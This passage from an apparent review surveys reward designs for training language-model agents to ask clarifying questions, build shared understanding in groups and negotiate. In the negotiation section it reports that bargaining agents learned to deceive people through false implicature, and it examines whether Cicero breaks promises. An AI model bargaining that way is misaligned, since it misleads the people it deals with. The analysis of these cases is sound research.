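Removing the keyword reward halved effectiveness, so a crude proxy can help when other rewards limit its mistakes. But this doesn't show that the keyword reward would work alone. Adding it to format, similarity and novelty left effectiveness at 0.145, which varied widely between runs. The experiment also used one small model and a test set of only about 40 ambiguous questions, and a changed answer isn't necessarily a better one. The researchers' own ratings are somewhat more reassuring, with the largest model's question quality rising from 0.71 after supervised training to 0.88 after reward training.

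*IntentRL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores questions by similarity in meaning instead of keywords. Its agent questions the user before a research tool spends about half an hour writing a report. Each question earns more the closer its meaning is to an item on a hidden list of what the user wants, and loses reward for repetition or straying off topic. Removing the penalties left the agent's score on prepared conversations at 2.43, but in simulated conversations the agent repeated itself more and the final reports got worse.

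When a language model judged the questions instead of the similarity measure, the report score fell from 43.65 to 39.65, about the same as asking no questions (39.39). However, the simulated user also used similarity to decide whether a question was relevant enough to answer, which favored the agent trained with the similarity measure. Reports improved up to nine rounds of questions and got worse at twelve. Nine rounds is a lot to ask of a real user, and the reward did not penalize the number of rounds.

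A judge can work well in other settings. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent with rewards based only on its format and a judge's ratings of its questions, not on completing the task. The agent's success rate with simulated users on MultiWOZ rose from about 26% to 46%, but its training conversations were also built from MultiWOZ. Deng and colleagues' judge also did well on the retail tasks used in training but failed on the airline tasks, so a judge's standard for good questions may not carry over to a new kind of task.

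### When information is worth nothing

Even a perfect measure of information wouldn't be enough to decide whether an agent should ask a clarifying question. Suppose someone asks whether the library is open on Friday. They mean this Friday with probability 0.7 and next Friday with probability 0.3. A right answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and asking which Friday they mean reduces the reward by c.

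If the library is open this Friday and closed the next, answering "yes" is right with probability 0.7. Asking first guarantees the right answer, for a total of 1 − c. Asking pays only if

1 − c > 0.7, or c < 0.3

Now suppose the library is open on both Fridays. "Yes" is right either way and worth 1, while asking first is worth 1 − c, so the question adds no value, however small c is.

The reply carries the same amount of information in both cases. Before it, the agent's uncertainty about the date, measured as entropy, is

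−0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 0.88 bits

The user's answer reduces the agent's uncertainty about what the user meant from 0.88 bits to zero. An agent rewarded for this reduction would earn 0.88 bits for asking, even when the library is open on both days.

CIGAsk partly avoids this problem because it measures the gain in predicting the answer, not the user's meaning. If the answer is "yes" for both dates, the reply adds little or nothing. But if the dataset labeled the request as ambiguous, CIGAsk's bonus would still add 0.3 for asking. Deng and colleagues' reward is more prone to the problem because it measures how well a model can predict the whole goal, including details that may not affect what the agent should do. It also gives more weight to details that are hard to predict, so a long card number can add more to the reward than the word "leather", even if getting either one wrong would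 ruin the order.

### Asking only if the reply could change the action

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, build an agent around this difference. Their method, REVOIR, requires no training. It uses a language model to estimate, at each turn, whether a question is worth asking:

1. The model lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight.
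2. It drafts questions and simulates the reply to each one under every possible meaning.
3. It drafts the answer it would give after each reply and scores that answer against the possible meanings.
4. It subtracts the costs of the messages and compares the result with the value of answering now. It asks only if asking comes out ahead.

Leaving aside the burden of asking, a reply can't make the expected result worse if the agent's probabilities are right and it can choose from the same actions as before, because the agent could ignore the reply and do what it would have done anyway. The expected result improves only if some possible reply would lead the agent to choose a different action, as when the library is open on just one of the Fridays.

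Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also show that their rule reduces to information gain if the value of the answer is replaced with the logarithm of the probability that the agent gives to the user's actual meaning, messages carry no penalty, and acting reveals nothing. In the library example, the expected score is then −0.88 bits before the reply and 0 after it, so asking is worth 0.88 bits. This holds whatever the opening hours, because the agent is now rewarded for knowing the date rather than for answering the question.

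REVOIR can also allow for users who correct a wrong answer. If the assistant says "Yes, it's open this Friday", someone who meant next Friday can say so. Let k be the cost of that correction. Answering first is then worth

0.7 + 0.3(1 − k) = 1 − 0.3k

Asking is better only if c, the penalty for a question, is below 0.3k, where k is the penalty for a correction. If the two penalties are equal, the agent should answer first, because only three users in ten will need to correct it. This assumes that a wrong guess does no harm before the user corrects it, which may be true when the agent gives opening hours but not when it deletes a file.

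The researchers tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions with simulated users and compared it with a version called REIGN that weighs information gain against costs. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, with the same word limits for both methods. The last two columns are for users who could correct an answer, and they count both corrections and questions.

| Method | Questions | Correctness | Questions and corrections | Correctness |
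|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Prompted to reason, then ask or answer | 3.8 | 0.541 | 5.1 | 0.568 |
| REIGN (information gain) | 5.3 | 0.540 | 6.9 | 0.577 |
| REVOIR (value of information) | 4.0 | 0.544 | 3.1 | 0.562 |

REVOIR's answers were about as good as those of the other methods that asked questions, and its main advantage was that it required less input from users. When users could correct it, its total number of questions and corrections fell at every word limit except the smallest, where it rose slightly from 1.9 to 2.2. The other methods' totals rose. However, REVOIR required more computation. Even at the smallest limit, it used about four times as many tokens as the prompted model.

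More reasoning alone didn't produce the same behaviour. Given more reasoning effort, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions and seemed to spend the extra effort composing its answer.

REVOIR did better on simulated household tasks, in which users have hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. For users it had no examples of, it satisfied 56% of preferences, about 13 points more than a model fine-tuned to ask questions. It also asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. Without examples of other users in its prompt, it satisfied 49.5%, so those examples account for about half of its lead.

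Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from four versions. When it used more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions, because the scoring didn't penalize length. A list that covers every reading is right whichever one the user meant, so a question adds nothing if reading the list takes no effort. Such a list is better than a question when the user could mean either of two Fridays, but it may not be when they could mean any of a dozen films.

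REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so if the agent needs two facts before it would change its answer, neither question seems worth asking on its own.

Nine people read finished REVOIR conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them, but no one used REVOIR live. The readers agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. But they accepted ten of the 18 answers that the simulated user had rejected, and six of those ten conflicted with the user's intended meaning. Answering first and waiting for a correction works only if the user notices the mistake, and these readers often didn't, even though they could see the intended meaning.

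## Group tasks: rewarding agents for shared knowledge

People can only correct a misunderstanding if someone notices it. In a group, everyone may say they agree and carry on while meaning different things, which researchers call false common ground.

The HCRC Map Task, a collection of 128 recorded conversations, contains many examples. One person, the giver, describes a route printed on their map to a follower, who has to draw it on a slightly different map of the same area. Some landmarks appear twice on one map and once on the other. If the giver's map has two parked vans and the giver says to go past "the parked van", the follower may say "okay" and go past the wrong one.

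In *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry*, Zhu, Rim and Pustejovsky (2026) analysed 13,077 references to landmarks in these conversations, using labels for what the speaker meant and what the listener understood. Listeners misunderstood 1.8% of the references overall, but 12% when one map showed the landmark twice. Those landmarks accounted for 7% of references but almost half of the misunderstandings. In 39% of the conversational threads about such a landmark, the pair reached a shared understanding and later lost it or became unsure, compared with 10% for landmarks that matched on both maps.

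Rewarding agreement makes the problem worse. Suppose that a follower who says "okay" without checking is wrong 12% of the time, that asking a checking question first always prevents the mistake, and that each turn subtracts 0.05 from the reward. If the follower gets 1 for saying "okay", the expected reward is 0.95 for saying it at once and 0.90 for checking first. If the follower instead gets 1 for drawing the right line, the expected rewards are 0.83 and 0.90, so checking is better. Rewarding speed regardless of the result also favors saying "okay" without checking.

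Rewarding the amount of checking wouldn't fix this. In another collection, partners with different views of a field of dots had to pick the same dot. Zhu and colleagues found that the failed conversations were longer and contained more hedging than the successful ones. Harder problems may have caused both the failures and the longer, more hedged conversations, but rewarding caution would still be a poor substitute for rewarding understanding.

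### Training an agent to slow a group down

In *Frictional Agent Alignment Framework* (FAAF), Nath, Graff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to step in when a group's beliefs conflict. In one task, a logic puzzle, a group sees four cards, such as U, S, 8 and 9, and has to decide which to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is U and 9, because an odd number behind U or a vowel behind 9 would break the rule. People often choose 8, which can't break the rule whatever is on its back.

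In a frictive state, participants hold contradictory beliefs about something relevant to the task. For example, one person wants to turn over 8 and another has seen why that won't help. A friction intervention prompts them to look at the evidence again, and it needn't take a side. The agent might ask what they would learn if 8 had a consonant on the back. On a strict reading, this definition misses a group that has unanimously settled on the wrong answer, such as U and 8, because its members' beliefs don't contradict each other.

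The training objective describes a game between two policies. Given a conversation x, the policy π_φ writes a description φ of the disagreement, and the policy π_f writes an intervention f:

min over π_φ, max over π_f: average of [P(f ≻ φ | x) − β · KL(π_f ‖ π₀) + β · KL(π_φ ‖ π₀)]

P(f ≻ φ | x) is the probability that an expert would rather make the intervention than leave the disagreement alone. π_f is trained to raise this probability and π_φ to lower it, which pushes π_φ towards disagreements that are hard to address well. The objective penalises both policies for moving away from the original model π₀. The second penalty has a plus sign because π_φ minimises the objective.

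The actual training is simpler. Nath and colleagues derive a loss from this game that needs only one model and a fixed set of examples. For each example, GPT-4o described the disagreement and wrote a better and a worse intervention. Let A be the amount by which training has raised the log probability of the better intervention relative to the worse one, given the conversation and φ. Let B be the same quantity without φ. The loss is

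(1 − β(A + B))²

It reaches zero when A + B = 1/β, so training has a definite target. DPO's loss, in contrast, keeps falling as the gap between the two replies widens.

The second task was to work out the weights of colored blocks with a balance scale. GPT-4o compared each trained model's interventions with those of a supervised model, and chose the trained model's at these rates:

| Training | Card puzzle | Blocks, simulated groups | Blocks, real groups' transcripts |
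|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.9% | 73.6% | 76.0% |
| DPO | 70.8% | 82.9% | 89.0% |
| FAAF | 75.7% | 91.5% | 90.9% |

On the real transcripts, FAAF's lead over DPO is within the margin of error. The evidence that describing the disagreement helps is mixed. In direct comparisons on the card puzzle, scored by a separate reward model, FAAF beat DPO 75.6% of the time, and a version trained without the descriptions beat DPO 74.0% of the time. Against IPO, a relative of DPO, FAAF won 79.6% of the time and the version without descriptions won 53.6%.

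A bigger limitation is that no group ever responded to these interventions. The judge rated how relevant or thought-provoking they looked, and GPT-4o had also written the training examples. Two people who checked samples mostly agreed on which intervention was better, but that doesn't show either one would have helped group members understand each other. Nath and colleagues leave tests with people to future work and warn that too much friction could halt a collaboration. Their training does little to prevent this, because each example compared two interventions without offering the option of staying silent.

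### Deciding when to intervene

Pustejovsky and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Frictive Policy Optimization for LLMs*, make the choice to intervene part of the policy. An intervention policy, π_int, looks at the history h and decides whether to act and how, for instance by clarifying, verifying or challenging. A generation policy, π_gen, then words the chosen action a as an utterance y. The probability of an utterance is therefore

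π(y | h) = Σ π_int(a | h) · π_gen(y | h, a), summed over actions a

Using one policy to choose the action and another to word it could help with credit assignment. If an agent interrupts at a bad moment with a well-worded question, a single reward for the utterance penalizes the wording along with the timing. With two policies, a designer can judge the timing by comparing different actions, and the phrasing by comparing different wordings of the same action.

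The framework scores an utterance by its expected information gain minus four kinds of risk: misplaced confidence, contradiction, confident mistakes that later turns build on, and settling on one interpretation of what someone wants without saying so. FAAF is one of several training methods that fit this framework.

In FAAF's tasks everyone sees the same cards or blocks, so a single history is enough. Zhu and colleagues extend the framework to cases like the Map Task, where the giver's history, h_g, and the follower's, h_f, contain different maps. They define a contradiction as

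ref(y | h_g) ≠ ref(y | h_f)

where ref is the landmark that the expression y picks out on each map. This affects who can be expected to intervene. A giver with two vans can see that "the parked van" is ambiguous. A follower with one van sees nothing wrong unless the directions don't fit it, so a reward that penalised the follower for not asking would often be unfair.

During training, a developer would have both maps and could reward the pair whenever both agents meant the same landmark. Zhu and colleagues didn't train a policy, so this remains untested.

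### Agreement as a by-product of accuracy

Agents can agree on beliefs that are false. Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025) mention in *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* that when they rewarded consensus in early experiments, the agents often became less accurate, though the paper gives no figures. In their main experiments, they rewarded accuracy and then measured whether the agents came to share beliefs.

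The agents, based on Llama-3-8B, played the participants in the card and block tasks. GPT-4o commented on the discussion at every turn, sometimes unhelpfully. In the simpler version of the card task, agents stated a position on each card without conversing. They earned 1 point for supporting a card that needed turning or opposing one that didn't, lost 1 for the reverse, and earned 0.5 for saying they were unsure.

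To teach agents to weigh the comments, Nath and Krishnaswamy added a term to the objective:

average R − λ₁ · KL(π ‖ π₀) − λ₂ · KL(π ‖ π with a disclaimer)

If the disclaimer that the comment "will definitely not improve your performance" changes the agent's response, the agent was presumably deferring to the comment without judging its content. An agent could also satisfy this term by ignoring every comment, but the trained agents evidently didn't, since the block score fell from about 14 to 7 when the researchers hid the comments in the conversational version.

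The table shows results for the version without conversation. The block score multiplies the number of beliefs the group shares by the proportion that are correct.

| Training | Block score | Card accuracy | New kinds of card solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating GPT-4o | 6.04 | 0.68 | −0.15 |
| DPO | 7.60 | 0.79 | 2.65 |
| PPO on accuracy | 7.81 | 0.78 | 2.80 |
| The same, with the disclaimer term | 10.87 | 0.85 | 3.18 |

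The agents in the last row did best on the block score even though they were never rewarded for agreeing. This makes sense when the evidence supports one answer, since agents that each get closer to the truth also get closer to each other. They wouldn't necessarily agree when several answers are equally good, such as two suitable names for a block, because rewarding accuracy gives them no reason to choose the same one.

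The last column is weaker evidence. The paper calls it common ground, but it counts the kinds of solution that came up during the discussion beyond those proposed at the start, so a group could score well by considering many solutions without agreeing on any. The new method also came out ahead in the conversational version, but the reward there came from a model of GPT-4o's preferences. The version without conversation is therefore the cleaner test of an accuracy reward.

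Nath and Krishnaswamy also define a composite evaluation score:

0.7 · agreement + 0.2 · correctness + 0.1 · format

Suppose each part of the score runs from 0 to 1. A group that agrees completely on false beliefs and uses the right format scores 0.8. A group whose beliefs are all correct, but whose agreement score is 0.3, gets 0.51. Training on this score could therefore teach agents to adopt each other's mistakes.

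In one of their example conversations, the agents agreed on a wrong answer even without a reward for agreement. They had to test the same rule about vowels and even numbers. One agent, called Unicorn, began with the correct answer, E and 5, but by the last turn Unicorn and both partners had settled on E, T and 2.

### Rewarding a written record

Mohapatra, Charlot and colleagues (2026), in *Frame of Reference*, tested whether a model could use common ground later. They wrote 400 questions about conversations in which two people either described rooms to find each other or compared similar pictures. For example, one person might ask the color of the sofa in the second house they had visited. The model has to work out which sofa this is and which person is asking.

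They first gave Llama 3.1 8B the whole conversation and used GRPO to reward correct answers, training on roughly 600 questions about synthetic conversations. They then tried to train the common ground itself by having the model write a record of the conversation, which later steps searched to answer a question. The reward for the record depended on whether the answer was correct. The table gives the average accuracy over all question types, as scored by a model judge.

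| Information used to answer | Training | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | None | 32.0% |
| Whole conversation | None, but with guidance and examples in the prompt | 49.0% |
| Whole conversation | Reward for the answer | 50.5% |
| Record in a fixed template | None | 23.5% |
| Record in a fixed template | Reward for the record | 16.5% |
| Record in any form | Reward for the record | 3.8% |

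Rewarding answers helped, though a better prompt helped almost as much. Rewarding the record, however, made the record less useful. Mohapatra and colleagues attribute this to credit assignment. The record's reward depended on whether the later steps produced the right answer, so poor records were rewarded when those steps succeeded anyway, and good records went unrewarded when errors in those steps led to a wrong answer.

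Suppose a good record leads to a correct answer 45% of the time and a poor one 25% of the time. If training compares one attempt with each, they tie about half the time, and the poor record scores higher in 29% of the remaining comparisons. But these errors should average out over enough attempts, so they explain slow learning better than a decline. The free-form result is especially hard to attribute to noise alone. The trained model came to write generic summaries, yet the untrained model's ordinary summaries had supported correct answers about 21% of the time in a simpler setup.

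Because the synthetic conversations came from a simulated world with known facts, a developer could check each item in a record against those facts without waiting to see whether it led to a correct answer.

### Rewarding each fact

In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to messages. In their method, CoSIR, two to four agents have to choose the best of four options. Each option scores −1, 0 or +1 on each of five attributes, and the option with the highest total is best. Each agent sees part of the table of scores and sends the others messages in ordinary language.

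Let Kᵢ be everything agent i has seen or heard, and let y* be the best option. A program calculates the probability of y* given Kᵢ by considering every table that fits. It then adds up how surprising the right answer would be to each agent:

Φ = −Σ log₂ P(y* | Kᵢ), summed over agents i

Chen and colleagues call this team surprisal. A fact's value is the amount by which it reduces Φ. If one agent reports option A's safety rating and this raises the probability of the best option from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two listeners, the report has a value of 2 bits. If both listeners already knew the rating, the report has no value. The reward is 0.7 times this value, because listeners randomly miss about 30% of messages, minus 0.01 for every statement.

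A request earns a reward based on what a truthful answer would be worth, whether or not anyone answers. The agents also learn to use what they hear by privately naming a choice and adding up the ratings they know. Each agent earns more for correct sums and for choosing an option that its own evidence supports. If its evidence gives option B a 0.6 probability of being best, it earns 0.6 for choosing B, even if A turns out to be best.

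The rules block some obvious tricks. An agent gets no reward for correctly guessing a rating it has neither seen nor heard, and invented ratings incur an extra penalty. An agent that reports a true rating that makes the best option look worse loses only the usual 0.01, but it gains nothing either. An agent that has guessed which option is best may therefore do better by reporting only the evidence for that option.

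CoSIR also doesn't quite reward common ground in Clark's sense, because Φ depends on what each agent knows and not on whether the agents know what the others know. An acknowledgement such as "got it" doesn't change Φ, so it earns no reward, even though it could tell the speaker which listeners had received the message.

Chen and colleagues tested the trained models on seven other group tasks, including choosing an option from scattered clues and combining facts from separate documents. For comparison, they trained models in the same rating game with a reward only for the team's final result. These are the average scores out of 100:

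| Model | Before training | Reward for final result | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

CoSIR raised all three models' scores on every task, but the gains are modest. Some are too small to distinguish from chance, such as Qwen3-4B's rise from 57.5 to 57.9 on combining documents. The largest was Qwen3-8B's rise from 64 to 75 on a test of making decisions from private clues.

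CoSIR succeeded where the reward for written records failed, probably in part because it could be calculated for each statement immediately. That requires a complete table of the facts, though, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that open-ended tasks would need another way to value information. All the teammates were models, so it's also unclear whether people would find the trained agents easier to work with.

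### What models still miss

Many communication failures persisted after CoSIR training. Across three of the test tasks, agents ignored a teammate's input in 22.8% of conversations, down from 26.3%, and went ahead without needed clarification in 32.0%, down from 36.4%. They withheld information about as often as before, in roughly 19% of conversations, and repeated steps in about 85%. On the private-clue test, Qwen3-4B still shared only a third of its private facts. Repetition and omission can occur together, as they did with the three instructors in CRAFT.

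Larger models also have trouble recognising when two people have misunderstood each other. Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-5 and two open models 200 references from the Map Task. With both maps, the models had to decide whether the giver and follower meant the same landmark. With only the giver's map, they had to decide whether the reference was ambiguous on it. On the 100 difficult references, no model got more than 43% right with both maps, while all three got at least 92% right with the giver's map alone.

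Zhu and colleagues conclude that having the right perspective matters more than having all of them. But the first of the two questions is harder, because it requires a model to work out what two people had in mind, while the model can answer the second by counting vans on one map.

A fairer test had models identify the landmark separately from each map, then flagged any difference between the two answers. With this method, Gemma-4-31B flagged all 13 misunderstandings that the speakers later repaired, compared with five when it saw both maps at once. GPT-5 flagged 13 with separate maps and 12 with both. But the measure doesn't count false alarms, so a system that flagged every reference would also have scored 13.

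With both maps, GPT-5 and Qwen3.6 sometimes listed the giver's two possible landmarks in their explanations and still concluded that the pair agreed. They also confused misunderstandings with references that the listener hadn't yet resolved. GPT-5 caught only 35% of the real misunderstandings and correctly ruled out a misunderstanding in only 26% of the unresolved cases. The reference labels also came largely from GPT-5, through a series of narrower questions, so part of the problem may be that Zhu and colleagues used a single question here. But a developer who used GPT-5 with that question to reward shared understanding would have rewarded about two thirds of the real misunderstandings as agreement.

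## Negotiation and social role-play: rewarding talk between parties with different goals

In a card or map task, everyone does better when they understand each other. A buyer and a seller also need to understand each other to make a deal, but the seller may get a better price if the buyer falsely believes that, for example, another customer is interested. Rewarding an agent for the seller's result can therefore train it to mislead as well as to communicate.

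### Dividing books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to bargain in English over five to seven books, hats and balls. Each side has private values for the items, and the full set is worth 10 points to each side. After talking, each side separately records the division it thinks they agreed on. If the records conflict or there is no deal, both score 0. Otherwise each scores the value of the items it receives.

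The agent first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. It then trained by REINFORCE against a frozen copy of the imitation model. In a conversation of T words, the word at position t earned

0.95^(T − t) · (score − average score)

In a 50-word conversation, the last word gets full credit and the first gets about 8%. This credit assignment is crude, because an opening demand can decide a negotiation.

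Lewis and colleagues froze the partner because the agents' language drifted away from English when both learned. They also added one imitation update after every four reward updates. In a separate version, the agent planned ahead by drafting 10 messages, simulating five continuations of each, and sending the message with the highest average score. The scores below count failed negotiations as 0.

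| Agent | Score with imitation model | Score with people | People's score | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reward training | 7.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

Lewis and colleagues report that reward training beat imitation in negotiations with people, but this holds only for negotiations that ended in a deal (6.4 points compared with 6.2). Across all negotiations, reward training lowered the agent's score with people and raised it with the frozen partner. The trained agents tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. The imitation model often gave in to these demands, while people often preferred to walk away with nothing. The two sides together averaged 10.5 points with the imitation agent and 8.8 with the most aggressive agent.

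The agent that combined reward training with planning also misused a grounding act by opening with "Deal" or "I agree" and then making a counteroffer, which frustrated people. In the human conversations, messages that began with these phrases usually came at the end, so the agent may have learned that the phrases make an offer more likely to succeed.

In another conversation, two hats were worth 5 points each to the agent, and four books and a ball were worth nothing to it. The agent first offered the ball in exchange for everything else. When the person refused, it asked for just the hats and gave up the books as if making a concession. The agent scored 10 and the person scored 6.

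The agent never stated anything false but, as in the closed garage example, it deceived through a false implicature. Its opening offer implied that it wanted the books, because people don't usually bargain for things they have no use for.

Lewis and colleagues found many cases like this and concluded that their agents had learned to deceive without anyone designing them to. They don't report how often the imitation agent or people did the same, so it's unclear how much the reward contributed. An agent could also behave this way without any model of the other person's beliefs, by asking for everything and then dropping whatever earned no points. But the reward certainly encourages the tactic, since it depends only on the items won.

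### Cicero: rewarding the moves and imitating the words

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory. They negotiate privately in pairs before each turn, then all move at once, and nothing binds them to their promises. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe Cicero, an agent that Meta built to play it. Cicero separates the choice of moves from the choice of words:

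1. A planner predicts what the other players will do, based on the board and the conversations, and chooses a move for Cicero.
2. The planned moves of Cicero and the player it is addressing become the message's intent.
3. A dialogue model writes messages to fit the intent.
4. Filters remove messages that make no sense, contradict the intent or would weaken Cicero's position.

The game reward trains the planner through simulated games without conversation. To predict a player's choice, the planner repeatedly applies the rule

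π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

τ(a) is the probability that a person would make move a after the same conversation, Q(a) is the move's expected value, and λ sets how closely the prediction follows human play. This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, applied to moves instead of utterances.

The dialogue model learned only by imitating messages from 40,408 human games. Bakhtin and colleagues labeled these messages with intents using a model trained on turns in which players seemed to be truthful about their plans. The game reward never updates the dialogue model, so it can't give a word a private meaning, which is what happened to "punk" in the translation game. The reward can still influence what Cicero communicates, because it shapes the intents and the last filter.

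Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league and scored 25.8% on average, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. The opponents had their own reasons to resist persuasion, so this is a stronger test than ratings of finished conversations. They didn't know they were playing an AI until Meta revealed it after the study.

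Bakhtin and colleagues call Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners," mainly because it bases each message on the move it intends at that moment. Experts judged about 93% of its unfiltered messages consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a dialogue model without intents.

However, Cicero makes a new plan whenever it sends or receives a message, and it plays the latest one. When it chooses its final move, it adds only 0.003 · log τ(a) to the expected value, where τ(a) is the probability that a person would make move a after the same conversation. If that probability is 90% for keeping a promise and 1% for some other move, this term favors keeping the promise by only about 0.014, so a fairly small gain in expected value from the other move could outweigh it. The last filter can also remove a message that would warn someone of an attack.

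*AI Deception* (2023) lists Cicero among systems that have learned to deceive people. It defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. This definition doesn't require a system to have beliefs or intentions, as the Center for AI Safety's newsletter explains.

The two sides partly apply different standards. If Cicero promises support, plans to give it and then attacks after making a new plan, its message matched its plan when it was sent but still left the other player with a false belief. Finding out whether this happened systematically would require counting broken promises, but the article on Cicero reports only how well messages matched plans. Whatever honesty Cicero has comes from its design, because the game reward has no term for honesty.

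### Sotopia-RL: dividing a conversation's score

Sotopia is a simulated environment in which two agents play characters with private goals. In one scenario, two friends camping on a cold night have only one blanket, which one wants to share and the other wants to keep. GPT-4o reads the finished conversation and scores each character on seven dimensions: achieving the goal, the relationship, knowledge gained, believability, keeping secrets, following social rules, and material benefit.

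Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, trained Qwen2.5-7B in this environment. To divide a conversation's score among its utterances, they had GPT-4o read the whole conversation and rate each utterance's contribution to the goal. Its reward is

r = G · A

where G is the goal score for the conversation, from 0 to 10, and A is the utterance's contribution, from 0 to 1. They compared this direct method with three alternatives. In an invented example, the friend who wants to share the blanket gets a goal score of 9 after a greeting (A = 0), a remark about the cold (A = 1/3) and a proposal to share (A = 1). The last column gives the actual goal scores of agents trained with each method.

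| Method | Greeting | Remark | Proposal | Trained agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same reward for every utterance | 9 | 9 | 9 | 5.61 |
| Whole reward for the key utterance | 0 | 0 | 9 | 6.64 |
| Shares that add up to 9 | 0 | 2.25 | 6.75 | 6.74 |
| Direct | 0 | 3 | 9 | 7.21 |

Only the direct method improved on the agent trained solely to imitate GPT-4o, which scored 6.76. Rewarding every utterance equally made the agent much worse. The third method is flawed in a subtler way, since it gives a useful remark less reward when the conversation contains other useful remarks.

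Yu and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate each utterance's contribution to the relationship and to knowledge. They rescaled the rewards for each dimension from 0 to 1 and averaged them with the goal reward.

These ratings depend on how the conversation turned out, which isn't known when the agent chooses its next message. The researchers therefore trained a reward model to predict each rating from the conversation up to that utterance, minimising the squared error. GRPO then used these predictions to compare 16 possible replies at each point. CollabLLM simulates how the conversation might continue after every reply, whereas this reward model learns from past conversations how similar replies tended to work out.

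The trained agent scored much higher when GPT-4o rated each utterance using the whole conversation (7.81) than when it used only the conversation up to that point (6.69, no better than imitation).

The value of the extra dimensions is less certain. Rewarding the goal alone gave a goal score of 7.21, the relationship alone 7.24, knowledge alone 6.93, and all three 7.81. Yu and colleagues suggest that the dimensions capture different aspects of a good conversation. But doubling the weight of any one lowered the score to between 7.05 and 7.41, and adding believability lowered it to 6.30, below the score for imitation. The drops from doubling a weight are about as large as the gain from combining the dimensions, so the result may depend heavily on the settings or the training run.

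The agent's partner in those comparisons was the imitation model. In the main test, with GPT-4o as the partner, the agent scored 7.17 on the 14 hard scenarios and 8.31 on the full set of 90. GPT-4o scored 6.97 and 8.19 in the agent's role. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (8.42) and another training method (8.41) scored slightly higher than the trained agent on the full set.

The reward did not penalize the agent for talking. Its messages averaged 77 words, compared with 37 for the imitation agent, and its conversations averaged 19.6 turns out of a maximum of 20. Yu and colleagues regard this as a sign of richer interaction. The reward may also have encouraged long messages, since the agent could pursue its goal, be friendly and exchange information in a single one.

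### How far people agree with the judge

Four people also scored how well the agents achieved their goals in the hard scenarios. They rated 28 conversations per agent, with two people reading each one.

| Agent | GPT-4o's score | People's score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotopia-π, an earlier method | 6.84 | 5.41 | 0.67 |
| Goal reward only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 0.75 |
| Goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 | 0.87 |

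The correlations are fairly high, but people's ratings showed only about half the improvement over Sotopia-π that GPT-4o's ratings did. Adding the two extra dimensions raised people's ratings by only 0.09, compared with 0.60 for GPT-4o's. With so few conversations, the 0.09 gain could easily be due to chance.

Yu and colleagues argue that the agent wasn't exploiting GPT-4o, because four other judge models also preferred it. This makes a weakness specific to GPT-4o less likely, but the models may share a bias toward something people value less, such as long, warm messages.

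GPT-4o's ratings of the contribution of individual utterances correlated with those of four people at 0.64 to 0.77, while the people's ratings correlated with one another at 0.72 to 0.93. GPT-4o is therefore a reasonable but imperfect substitute for a human reader. None of these people talked to the agent, so the study can't show whether they would have walked away from it, as people did from the bargaining agents.

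### Predicting the effect of the next message

Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, have the agent write a private strategy before each reply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then estimates how far the agent has achieved its goal before and after the reply, on a scale from 0 to 10. If the estimate starts at s and changes by g, the reward is

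½ · [1 + g / (10 − s)] for a gain, or ½ · [1 + g / s] for a loss

The agent earns a reward of 0.75 if the judge's estimate rises from 6 to 8, 0.5 if it stays the same, and about 0.33 if it falls from 6 to 4. Because the judge makes its estimate before the partner responds, the agent gets credit for a message that seems persuasive even if the partner would have rejected it.

These estimates are also noisy. When the researchers changed a space, a punctuation mark or a single word without changing the meaning, the variance of the scores reached 0.6. They therefore use the goal reward only if the scores of the candidate replies have a variance above 0.3. Otherwise they reward the reply that best follows the strategy. Noise alone can exceed this threshold, so some accidental differences probably still count as progress.

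They multiply either reward by a term that falls when the reply repeats word pairs from the agent's previous message. This should discourage the repeated demands that put people off the bargaining agents, although a reworded demand might escape the penalty.

The strategy has its own reward, which includes the judge's prediction of how the conversation would end if the agent followed that strategy. Removing this prediction lowered the score on the hard scenarios from 7.63 to 7.20, about as much as removing the goal reward for replies (7.21).

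With GPT-4o as the partner, the full method scored 8.78 on all scenarios and 7.65 on the hard ones, well above Sotopia-RL. Most of that performance came from imitating GPT-4o's strategies and replies, which alone scored 8.27 and 7.11. The rewards added about half a point. Three linguistics students who compared samples generally preferred this method's strategies and replies to those of versions trained one stage at a time, but again no one talked to the agent.

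### Keeping guesses that help both sides

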